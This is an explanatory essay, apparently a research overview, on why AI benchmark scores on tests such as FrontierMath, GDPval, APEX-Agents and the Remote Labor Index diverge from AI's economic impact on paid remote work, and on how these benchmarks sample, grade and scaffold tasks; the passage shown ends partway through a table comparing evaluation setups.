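# Why AI benchmarks miss much of paid remote work, and why economic impact may trail benchmark scores

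## Benchmarks, jobs and the gap between them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track their progress, and for several years new systems have reached top scores on one benchmark after another. Paid work has changed more slowly. AI systems fail most of the ordinary freelance projects that researchers give them, and economists find that AI has had small effects on employment overall. There are several competing explanations for this gap, and they lead to different expectations. A large effect is probably coming if firms are only slow to use what AI can already do, but it may be further off if test scores overstate what AI can do.

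### How a score comes about

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes 300 questions that range from upper-undergraduate level to problems that even winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, find challenging. Each question has one definite answer, such as a whole number or a matrix. A program compares the model's final answers with the stored answers, so nobody has to read the reasoning, and the score is the share that match.

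A percentage like this is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Epoch AI got one by running a competition at MIT, where about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts worked in eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's small model o4-mini beat the average team, but not the teams' combined score.

Most commissioned work can't be graded by a program that looks up the right answer. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes two other ways to grade it. In APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor with tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, another AI model checks the answer against a rubric, which is a list of stated requirements. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better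 one or call it a tie.

The resulting percentages are not interchangeable. A model that meets thirteen of the twenty requirements on each of twenty assignments scores 65% on the rubric, but if all the requirements matter, a client can use none of the results as they stand. A model that does thirteen of the assignments perfectly and fails the other seven completely also scores 65%, and the client can use thirteen results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes something close to the first case. Epoch AI's staff tried leading models on their own office tasks, including graphic design and research planning. The two best models averaged 65% of the rubric, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

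A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates systems. The ceiling may be below 100%. Some of the professionals' work on GDPval leaves little room for improvement, so it is unclear, as Brand and Burnham point out, how many outright wins are possible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists FrontierMath scores of 2% at the start, 24% with OpenAI's o3 model, and 40.7% as the result for 2025. By the following autumn, less than two years after the 2% score, FrontierMath was nearly saturated.

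Most benchmarks of paid work test agents rather than chatbots. A chatbot only replies to messages, so if its reply contains figures for a spreadsheet, a person has to open the spreadsheet and type them in. An agent is the same kind of model running in a loop, inside software called a scaffold that gives it the assignment and a set of tools. The model asks to use a tool, for example to open a file, and the scaffold carries out the request and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step, and the loop continues until the model submits its work or runs out of time or money.

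A benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget together, and the quality of the scaffold can change it considerably. The APEX-Agents scaffold offers 79 tools, from listing files to editing a document's footer, and Brand and Burnham suspect that it lowers models' scores. Many of the tools only wrap common Python packages that models could probably use better directly, and models also have to manage the long list. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". Poor elicitation makes a system look weaker than it is, so benchmark scores can be too low as well as too high.

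### Tasks and jobs

Remote work here means work whose inputs and outputs pass through a computer, wherever the worker sits. Most of an office accountant's work qualifies, while most of a dentist's does not. A video call with an unhappy customer also counts, but GDPval and APEX-Agents include nothing like it. In both benchmarks, the agent gets a single prompt, works alone and submits a single set of results.

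A task is one piece of work with a result, while a job is a lasting bundle of tasks, responsibilities and relationships. One of the GDPval tasks that Brand and Burnham summarize is for an account manager at a company that makes medical equipment. A prospective client has asked for a quote, which the account manager should prepare as an Excel file using a spreadsheet of prices. The quote must meet certain World Health Organization standards, which are available on the web. This is real skilled work, and an expert can compare two versions of it and say which is better.

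The rest of the account manager's job is harder to turn into a benchmark task. Someone had to find the hospital and work out whether it has the money this year or is collecting quotes to push down a competitor's price. The account manager may need a sales director's permission for a discount. If the factory can't meet the delivery date, the account manager has to decide whether to tell the hospital now or wait a week. If the wrong model arrives in March, the hospital will call the account manager who wrote the quote in October. An AI that wrote every quote perfectly would save the account manager hours, but people would still have to do most of this other work.

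If AI saturates the present benchmarks of paid work, Brand and Burnham expect execution to speed up and people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do with coding agents. Polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) indicates that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Computer work is also only part of most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counts "an AI as good as most human experts" at computer-based intellectual tasks as a form of general intelligence, but he says this definition leaves out most actual jobs.

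The distinction has limits, because employers can redraw jobs. A company that could buy perfect quotes for a few dollars might reorganize its sales department so that fewer people handle more clients. Freelancers also sell something close to single tasks, since a client sends a brief and some files and pays for the finished work. A benchmark's self-contained format is therefore less artificial for freelance projects than for office work, which makes freelance projects a fairer test of whether AI can do work that people pay for.

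### The puzzle

AI models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects, and in July 2026 the best agent completed 15.8% of them to a professional standard, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

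The two numbers look odd together because people would rank the difficulty the other way around. Very few people can answer the harder FrontierMath questions, but a great many can do the kind of freelance work in the index. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one.

The results look odd together partly because the two figures measure different things. One is the share of questions where the AI's answer matched the expected one, and the other is the share of projects where human evaluators found the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The freelance figure also became outdated quickly. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites a score of 41.3% for Anthropic's newer model Fable 5.2, which Anthropic published in November. Most projects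 still fail at that rate, but the shortfall has shrunk a lot in four months, and any explanation of the puzzle should cover both why it exists and why it is shrinking so fast.

Mathematics is a reason not to dismiss high benchmark scores. An earlier essay, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, reasonably argued that problems with short checkable answers call for different skills from writing proofs or from a mathematician's job. Todd also thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The scores were a better guide than these doubts to AI's progress on the part of a mathematician's job that critics had singled out, though the job still includes more than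 proving theorems.

### The measurement gap and the adoption gap

"AI scores well and little has changed" runs two separate shortfalls together. The measurement gap is the difference between what a benchmark score suggests an AI can do and what it can do in real work. The adoption gap is the difference between what it can do in real work and the effect it has had on firms and the economy. Write S for the ability that the score suggests, C for the ability in real work and E for the effect so far, and the whole distance splits in two:

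S − E = (S − C) + (C − E)

Nobody has a common unit for the three, so this is a way to keep track of them, not a formula for calculation. It makes clear that a small E alone is no evidence about which bracket is large.

To study the measurement gap, researchers have to give AI real work and have competent people judge the result as they would a colleague's or contractor's. Epoch AI did this in its office trial, which it repeated in November 2026 with newer systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the repeat trial, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of general capability, met the standard for employees. This evidence comes from one small organization with unusual work, but it bears directly on C because the results don't depend on anyone's willingness to buy or install anything.

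Measuring the adoption gap requires records of what firms and workers did, such as payrolls, output, prices and job postings. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* summarizes a study in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared US employment across age groups and across occupations with more and less exposure to AI. After ChatGPT was introduced, employment fell among early-career workers in the more exposed occupations. Older workers and people in less exposed occupations saw no such fall, so total employment changed little. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for interest rates and remote work, and when they left out the technology industry. Freelance markets are another source of records. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with the platform Upwork, reports that demand is shifting between services and that projects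 involving AI have larger budgets.

Employment data alone cannot show whether AI is able to do a job. Total employment could be stable because AI cannot do the jobs, or because it can and firms have not yet adopted it. Even the fall in employment among young workers is ambiguous, since employers may stop hiring juniors because AI already does their work or because they expect that it soon will. Conversely, an AI could pass every trial in an office like Epoch's and have no effect on the economy for years.

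Closing the measurement gap would not close the adoption gap, or the reverse. Even if a benchmark score matched exactly the share of real work that AI could do, the adoption gap would be just as wide, because a firm would still have to connect the AI to its files, decide who answers for mistakes and change how people spend their day. If every firm put AI to use the moment it became good enough, the adoption gap would vanish, but economic impact would still trail the scores if benchmarks still overstated what AI can do. Epoch came close to such immediate adoption with one task. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

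The two gaps are sometimes hard to tell apart. If an agent writes a bad quote because nobody gave it the current price list, the failure could belong to either one. The sensible test is probably whether the agent would have succeeded with the access and instructions that a new employee gets. If so, the firm has an adoption problem, but if the quote is still wrong when the agent has the price list, the manual and the old emails, the problem is the AI's capability.

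Four of the main explanations mostly concern the measurement gap. The first is that benchmark builders chose work that was easy to specify and grade, so scores rose on an unrepresentative sample. The second, and the most quoted, is that AI loses track or accumulates errors on long assignments, and its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time, is still too short for much real work. The third is that the difficulty lies in dealing with the authority, interests and unwritten knowledge of the people around a job. The fourth is that AI can produce most of what a client wants but lacks the judgment to notice what is still wrong, and clients reject work that is only mostly right. The remaining explanation, which concerns the adoption gap, is that firms reorganize slowly around any new technology, however good it is.

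These can all be partly true, even of a single sale. The medical equipment company's AI might write a flawless quote, the part a benchmark can grade. But over a five-month negotiation, it might lose track of a promise made in the second month, miss that the head of surgery dislikes the supplier, or send a technically correct letter that annoys the purchasing office. The company may also never have given it access to the email system.

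## The view that benchmarks measured what was cheap to build and grade

In a 2025 essay, *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, Epoch AI gave a historical explanation for the measurement gap. In 2016, language model researchers tended not to think of their systems as doing useful work, because the systems weren't capable of it. Small, simple tasks that cost little to build were enough to tell whether one model was better than another. AI then improved faster than researchers had expected, and these tasks were still the standard tests when people began to ask how much paid work AI could do.

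The essay describes the benchmarks of its time. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the Remote Labor Index came out a month later, and several more benchmarks of paid work followed in 2026, from people who expected AI to do some of that work. These newer benchmarks allow a check on Epoch's argument that wasn't possible when Epoch made it. If the gap arose because benchmarks used stand-ins that were cheap to build and grade, better samples of work should close it.

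### How cheap tasks crowd out real work

Researchers rerun a benchmark for every new model. People have to be paid to grade the answers each time, while grading by a program is almost free, so researchers have a strong reason to choose tasks that a program can grade. SWE-bench Verified, a key test of AI coding in 2025, is a typical example. The AI receives a codebase and a description of a bug, and a program runs tests on its fix. Epoch AI found in June 2025 that the bugs were mostly small and clearly described, and that over 80% of them came from just five Python codebases. It was still one of the best coding tests available, and a model that scored near the maximum could very probably fix small and medium Python bugs on its own. But software developers also have to work out what a customer meant by a vague request, which no test program can check.

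The effect on a score is easy to write down. Let p be the share of a job's tasks that a program can grade, a the AI's success rate on those tasks and b its success rate on the rest. A benchmark made only of gradable tasks measures a, while the success rate on the whole job is pa + (1 − p)b. The benchmark overstates it by

a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b)

Suppose a program can grade 30% of the tasks, and the AI succeeds at 90% of those and 30% of the others. A benchmark made only of the gradable tasks gives a score of 90%, but the AI's success rate across all the tasks is 48%. Leaving out the other tasks would not distort the score if the AI did them equally well, so an explanation based on sampling also has to explain why the AI does better on the tasks a program can grade.

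Training is probably a large part of the reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Automatic grading costs little, so developers can give a model far more practice at work that a program can check than at work that needs a human judge. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, call benchmarks a primary driver of agent development because they shape what developers train agents on as well as how they test them.

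Some of the resulting gains may be very narrow. All the code behind SWE-bench Verified is public, so models had probably seen it in training, and Epoch AI rated the risk of contamination as high. Mathematics is the best counterexample, since models that practised on problems with checkable answers went on to solve open problems. Nobody knows yet how much that practice helps with tasks such as negotiating a price.

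Benchmark builders also choose the difficulty to suit the models. A test on which every model scores 0% or 100% can't rank them, so builders look for tasks slightly beyond current systems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a familiar recipe of text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that take an expert several hours at most, and that experts still do better than AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed this recipe and lasted unusually long before models saturated it. The difficulty of such a test depends on what models couldn't do when researchers wrote it, which has little to do with what employers pay for. A rise in scores from near zero to near 100% shows that models can now do tasks chosen to be slightly beyond earlier models.

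Realistic tasks cost more because experts have to write and check them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that reviewing GDPval's tasks cost $566,296. OpenAI had reported that an average of five people reviewed each task, and that judging a model's output took 109 minutes. Assuming that reviewing a task takes about as long as judging an output, 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations would take roughly 12,000 hours to review, which the estimate prices at those occupations' average wages. The true cost was probably higher because the estimate leaves out the time spent writing the tasks, though Wan and colleagues have only low-to-medium confidence in the figure.

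Cheap benchmarks are still possible where AI is weak. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. Top models got about 40% right. For most other kinds of work, Epoch expects useful new benchmarks to take more time and money than the old ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) takes a more pessimistic view, arguing that AI progress uses up benchmarks and that the human judgment needed to replace them is scarce and undervalued.

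One way to avoid the cost of grading is to use judges who already evaluate human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with conference papers, law review articles and short-story contests.

### What the benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared agent benchmarks with the US labor market. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of them. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-5 the instructions for each sampled task and two lists based on O\*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations and the work they involve. One list sorts work by field, starting from 23 job families such as management or law, and the other sorts it by skill, with 41 activities such as getting information. GPT-5 marked every entry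 that a task involved, and the researchers compared the results with official employment and pay figures. When they checked 90 of the sampled tasks by hand, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

The computer and mathematical field gets by far the most benchmark tasks, although by this study's count it has only 7.6% of US employment. Wan and colleagues, citing the same study, put mathematics and coding at 39.7% of benchmarking effort and 3.5% of jobs. The two employment figures don't match, but the benchmarks are heavily tilted toward coding on either one.

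The neglected fields include some that people do mostly on computers:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Management is also one of the fields with the largest total pay, so neither the medium of the work nor its pay explains why benchmark builders neglect it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience", meaning that builders favor fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify.

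The study counts a field or skill as covered if at least one benchmark task matches it. By that definition, GDPval, the broadest single benchmark, covers 47.8% of the fields (11 of 23 job families) and 58.5% of the skills. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the fields (13 of 23) and 85.4% of the skills. These figures can mislead in two ways. Law counts as covered with only 0.3% of the examples, and the lists include physical work, such as roofing, that benchmarks for computer agents don't need to cover. For remote work, the small number of management and law tasks is more worrying than the missing job families.

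The tilt toward coding may also be less harmful than it appears. An agent that can write software can use it to reconcile accounts or analyze a survey, and Wang and colleagues accept that coding ability could speed up many other kinds of work. But they caution that general coding tests miss what is particular to those fields. For example, an agent might write a tax-return script that runs without errors but applies last year's rules. The study also gives every example equal weight regardless of quality, so a shopping query generated by a program counts as much as a GDPval task that experts spent hours on.

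### Whose work to sample

OpenAI's remedy was to build GDPval around the knowledge occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute over 5% of US GDP. *GDPval* (2025) presents this breadth as an advantage over tests of a single field such as software. It also argues for measuring AI's abilities directly, because adoption rates and GDP growth show an economic effect only after it has happened.

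In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval and a newer benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, for selecting fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. This description of Agents' Last Exam comes from a competitor. SemiAnalysis argues that AI's impact is very uneven and will become more so, and that many tasks already don't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. It concludes that a benchmark meant to track the best models should cover the fields where those models matter most.

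SemiAnalysis released its own benchmark, GDPx, on November 1, 2026. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, biology, law and the use of AI to improve AI. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 12%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% within four weeks.

Much of this dispute comes from people wanting to know different things. Someone who wants to know how much of today's wage bill AI could affect needs a sample weighted by wages. A chip company choosing between two expensive models learns little from how well they write a property manager's letters. Wan and colleagues' findings give some support to SemiAnalysis's premise that AI use is uneven. They estimated that chatbots could save workers at least a quarter of their time on 7,159 O\*NET tasks, and found little or no use of Anthropic's Claude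 for 79.4% of them. But people may be ignoring AI on those tasks because the savings aren't worth the effort or because their employers are slow to adopt it, and only the first reason supports leaving the tasks out of a benchmark. The tasks that justify a frontier model's price will also change whenever the price does.

A third option would be to sample what people already ask AI to do. Wan and colleagues tried this with about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations. They found at least 50 usable requests for only 143 of O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. They estimate that even a far more expensive search would have covered fewer than 40% of the activities. A benchmark built this way would mostly miss work that people don't yet use AI for.

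Low scores on GDPx need the same caution as high scores on older tests. Kan and colleagues call its difficulty its most notable feature because it leaves room to distinguish between future models. They, too, value difficulty for current models, so the 19.3% score does not estimate how much of a chip designer's or lawyer's work AI can do. Safety filters also lower some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and tasks in law and finance normally earn no partial credit.

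Many of the people who make or pay for benchmarks have a commercial interest in them. OpenAI built GDPval and sells models that compete on it. SemiAnalysis published its GDPx results in a paid newsletter, with a notice that it was hiring for the project, and made the tasks with 14 specialized data companies. Such companies often sell training data to AI developers, and a test that shows models doing badly in their specialty is good advertising. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Epoch AI and DeepMind researchers put different benchmarks on a single scale. These interests don't make a score wrong, but they give outsiders a reason to ask why a builder chose the fields and level of difficulty it did.

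### Benchmarks written by AI

If experts' time is the main cost, AI could write the tests instead. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler tried this in *Self-building benchmarks* (November 2025) for occupations in business and finance, management, and computing. A model wrote each exam in stages: an overview, instructions, materials such as an invented dataset, the format for answers, an answer key, and a program to grade the submissions. The same model then checked the exam for faults. An exam failed if, for instance, its answer key didn't get full marks.

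Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and o3 for only 16%, though the researchers had developed the procedure using Claude. One of o3's rejected exams was supposed to test whether a programmer could fix errors in a program, but candidates only had to report on the answer sheet whether their own tests had passed.

The average score on the valid exams rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66.5% for models released in 2025. But to keep the exams simple, the researchers left out any task that needed tools or images, and this alone removed most of the tasks. Only 149 of 2,058, about 7%, remained.

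A more basic problem is that these exams still need an answer key, so a model has to turn open-ended work into questions with right answers. AI averaged 79.9%, one of its best results, on a financial controller's duty to evaluate accounting staff and carry out promotions and dismissals. A text exam can test whether someone can identify which of four invented employees missed their targets, but not whether they can dismiss a colleague fairly and keep the rest of the team. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, who received credits from OpenAI for using its models, warn that results from AI testing AI could stop reflecting real-world performance. They had no results from human workers for comparison.

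In 2026, Wan and colleagues extended the idea to all 2,087 work activities by using synthetic tasks. One model plays a worker and describes a request that saved time on the job. A stronger model checks that the request is realistic and answerable, and another compares AI systems' answers. At least 50 tasks for each of 43 GDPval occupations cost less than $1,000. Across ten AI models, the results had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. In most comparisons, they predicted those scores at least as well as general capability tests did.

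That is impressive for the price, but Wan and colleagues concede that GDPval has better data. GDPval tasks require finished products, such as a legal brief, while the synthetic tasks test a chatbot's answers, such as the research that goes into the brief. A rank correlation also shows only that models rank in a similar order on the two tests, so the best model on both could still produce nothing that an employer would accept.

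### What better sampling can fix

If the older benchmarks had measured the wrong ability, models that did well on them would often do badly on benchmarks of paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for this split in a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, including GDPval. It used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain the pattern of scores. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and the economic benchmarks formed no separate factor. For each economic benchmark, a model's average score on the other eleven predicted most of the differences between models (about 77% of the variance). Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, so a single average misses only a little.

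Newer models tend to be better at everything, which would make scores rise together even if the benchmarks measured separate abilities. Zhu adjusted for release date, and the economic benchmarks still did not form a separate factor. However, the eleven benchmarks used to predict each economic benchmark included the other economic ones, which made the prediction easier. Zhu also had no data on how the models perform in workplaces.

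These results make it unlikely that the cheap benchmarks ranked models by an irrelevant skill, but the scores could rank models correctly and still be far too high as estimates of real work. A benchmark can also draw its tasks from the right occupation and leave out most of what makes the work hard. Wang and colleagues found that 27% of benchmark tasks needed only one of the 41 skills they considered. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole jobs.

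Even a perfect sample of tasks could give a misleading picture of AI's economic impact. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) argues that benchmarks mostly measure how well an AI does individual tasks, while economic change may depend on how well AI systems coordinate with people and with one another. It proposes testing how output grows as more copies of the same AI work together, while computing power per copy stays fixed. It also calls for records of how much firms spend on AI compared with their human payroll.

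Epoch's office trial, in which no model met the standard for employees, is closer to real work than most benchmarks because it used tasks that the staff had to do. Such a trial includes the tasks behind both a and b in the formula above, so it mostly removes the sampling error for that office. The low success rate still needs explaining. Cheap benchmarks explain why people are surprised that AI fails at so much ordinary work, but better benchmarks only measure those failures more accurately.

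Some of the older benchmarks are still worth keeping, because a trial on a complete assignment can show that an AI failed without showing why. Epoch AI argues that reasoning benchmarks help here, since an AI may fail a practical task when it can't reason through a problem that comes up along the way. If a model solves such problems well in isolation but still fails the assignment, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as the length of the work or information that nobody wrote down.

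## What benchmarks drawn from paid work measure

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks that test AI on work people pay for. The top scores were far apart:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a professional | Judge | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts in the occupation | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | AI model with a rubric | 30% |
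| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | Trained human evaluators | 4% |

AI seems to have nearly caught up with professionals when judged by GDPval alone, but to have barely started when judged by the Remote Labor Index alone. Much of the gap between the scores comes from how each benchmark's builders chose, set and graded the tasks.

### Office tasks from 44 occupations

For *GDPval*, OpenAI recruited people with at least four years' experience in an occupation (14 on average) and had them write tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the expert's own finished product, against which AI output is judged. The paper reports that the average task takes an experienced person about seven hours, though half of the full set takes four hours or less. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks.

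In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports on an insurance claim, along with some images, into a single PDF. The AI model gets the same request and files.

A grader from the same occupation then sees the request with two or more unlabeled pieces of work and ranks them. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work is rated as good as the human's or better. In OpenAI's first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. Some unlabeled work still revealed its source, because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement.

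Work that loses on GDPval is often usable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing entries were, and the most common answer was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Only about 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", which covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In another 23%, the second expert preferred the AI's work to the human's. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok also frequently left out files that their responses said they would provide.

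### A search through 166 files

The tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) are shorter, but the agent has to find the information it needs. Mercor put bankers, consultants and lawyers into teams and had them act out 33 client projects. One expert played the client, and the others took roles such as partner or associate. Over five to ten days they sent emails, did research and made spreadsheets and slides. Each project produced a "world" of 166 files on average, with its own mail, chat and calendar. The experts then wrote tasks that require an agent to use that world, without web access.

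In one of the shorter tasks, the agent has to give the price-to-earnings ratio (share price divided by profit per share) of a company with the ticker KVUE. It has to take the price from a valuation model in the files and the profit from annual accounts with a particular date. Most of the work is finding the right model and accounts in a file system that also holds duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. In about 88% of the tasks, the agent only has to reply with a message, as it does here. In the rest, it has to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts who hadn't written the tasks tried 96 of them and took 1.37 hours on average.

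Each task's rubric has one to ten requirements, about four on average, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. In a test on 747 verdicts, the AI judge agreed with human experts 98.5% of the time, probably because the experts had already made the difficult judgments when they wrote the rubrics, which consist of short statements that are either true or false of the answer. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also had the top score in the first results, at 24.0%. Despite this apparent conflict of interest, it wrongly passed only one of the 84 requirements on which the researchers checked its grading of its own work.

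Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times with each agent and found the agents unreliable. GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0% every time. The second figure is the relevant one for a bank that wants to hand over such work without checking it.

### Real freelance projects

For the Remote Labor Index, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought past work from freelancers. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who received an average of $41 per sample, and a few dozen came from elsewhere (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project includes the client's brief, any input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The freelancers reported an average of 28.9 hours per project, but some very long projects raise the average, and half took 11.5 hours or less.

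The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include a lot of video, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio and architecture. In one, a client wants five short animations to market a new pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models. The animations should show features such as a stem that comes off so that the user can replace the battery. The input is a handful of pictures. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the project, and GPT-5 failed it.

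Evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Three evaluators spend up to 20 minutes each on a project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, like those in APEX-Agents, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

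The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every project that the evaluators had passed. They also judged a random sample of 50 projects themselves and found no good work that the evaluators had rejected.

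The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The failures were often basic. In roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the AI submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files, and many had several faults. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Scale AI reports that in the engagement ring project, an agent ignored the client's picture and generated images of two new rings that didn't match each other. The few successes were mostly in audio, images and code, such as sound effects for a retro video game, Halloween advertisements and an interactive chart.

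### Why the scores were so far apart

Different models had the top scores in February, but a single model's scores show the same spread. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, 23% on APEX-Agents, and 2.5% on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

Task length does not match the order of the scores. If length were the main problem, agents should have scored highest on APEX-Agents, which has by far the shortest tasks, but they did not. Later results on the Remote Labor Index, which has the longest projects, also showed no drop in success on projects that had taken people longer.

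Strict scoring explains part of the low result on APEX-Agents. Suppose an agent meets each of four requirements 74% of the time, and meeting one doesn't make it more likely to meet another. It will meet all four only 30% of the time:

0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.30

The all-or-nothing rule accounts for much less than the whole difference from GDPval. Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the requirements on a task and passed 24.0% of the tasks, so partial credit would have added only about 15 points. Every model scored zero on at least 40% of its runs, probably because agents that found the right file got most things right and those that didn't got nothing right.

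GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have almost the same rule, since both count AI work that is at least as good as the professional's. But if an AI's work is always worse and graders pick the wrong winner a fifth of the time, GDPval still counts a fifth of the comparisons as wins for the AI. On the index, work passes undeservedly only if at least two of the three evaluators are mistaken, and in the first round the researchers also had to miss the error in their audit. This difference in grading makes scores near zero less likely on GDPval, but it can't explain a gap of 70 points.

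The builders also selected for difficulty in different ways. Mercor's experts could try out leading AI agents while writing tasks and revise the tasks in response. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Including Upwork's writing jobs would have raised scores on the index, although nobody has measured by how much. OpenAI screened out tasks that seemed too simple but kept research and writing, which make up most of GDPval.

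Agents probably score low on the index mainly because of the kind of output it requires. An agent can check a memo by rereading it, but to check an animation it has to watch it, and to check a floor plan it has to compare the drawing with the client's sketch. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't verify their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. Even when the output was an ordinary office file, the three best models on APEX-Agents scored five to seven points lower than when it was a message.

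The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that on GDPval in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did much better against professionals on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations than on plain text. It suggests that neat layout may have swayed the graders in the model's favor.

The effect of output format is hard to separate from the effect of an agent's tools. In one scaffold for the Remote Labor Index, Photoshop wouldn't run, so agents had to use the less capable GIMP. Another scaffold steered them toward Google's video generator Veo, which often garbled text. A model could plan a good advertisement and still fail because Veo misspelled the client's slogan. The 4% result therefore partly reflected the software around the models.

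### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Researchers changed that software considerably over the following months. The main differences between the first evaluations and those of July 2026 were:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Scale AI's desktop scaffold, the open-source OpenHands, or a finished product such as Manus | Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, with an added tool for operating desktop programs |
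| Time limit | One hour by default on the desktop scaffold | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review before submission | Left to the agent | A second agent criticizes the work |

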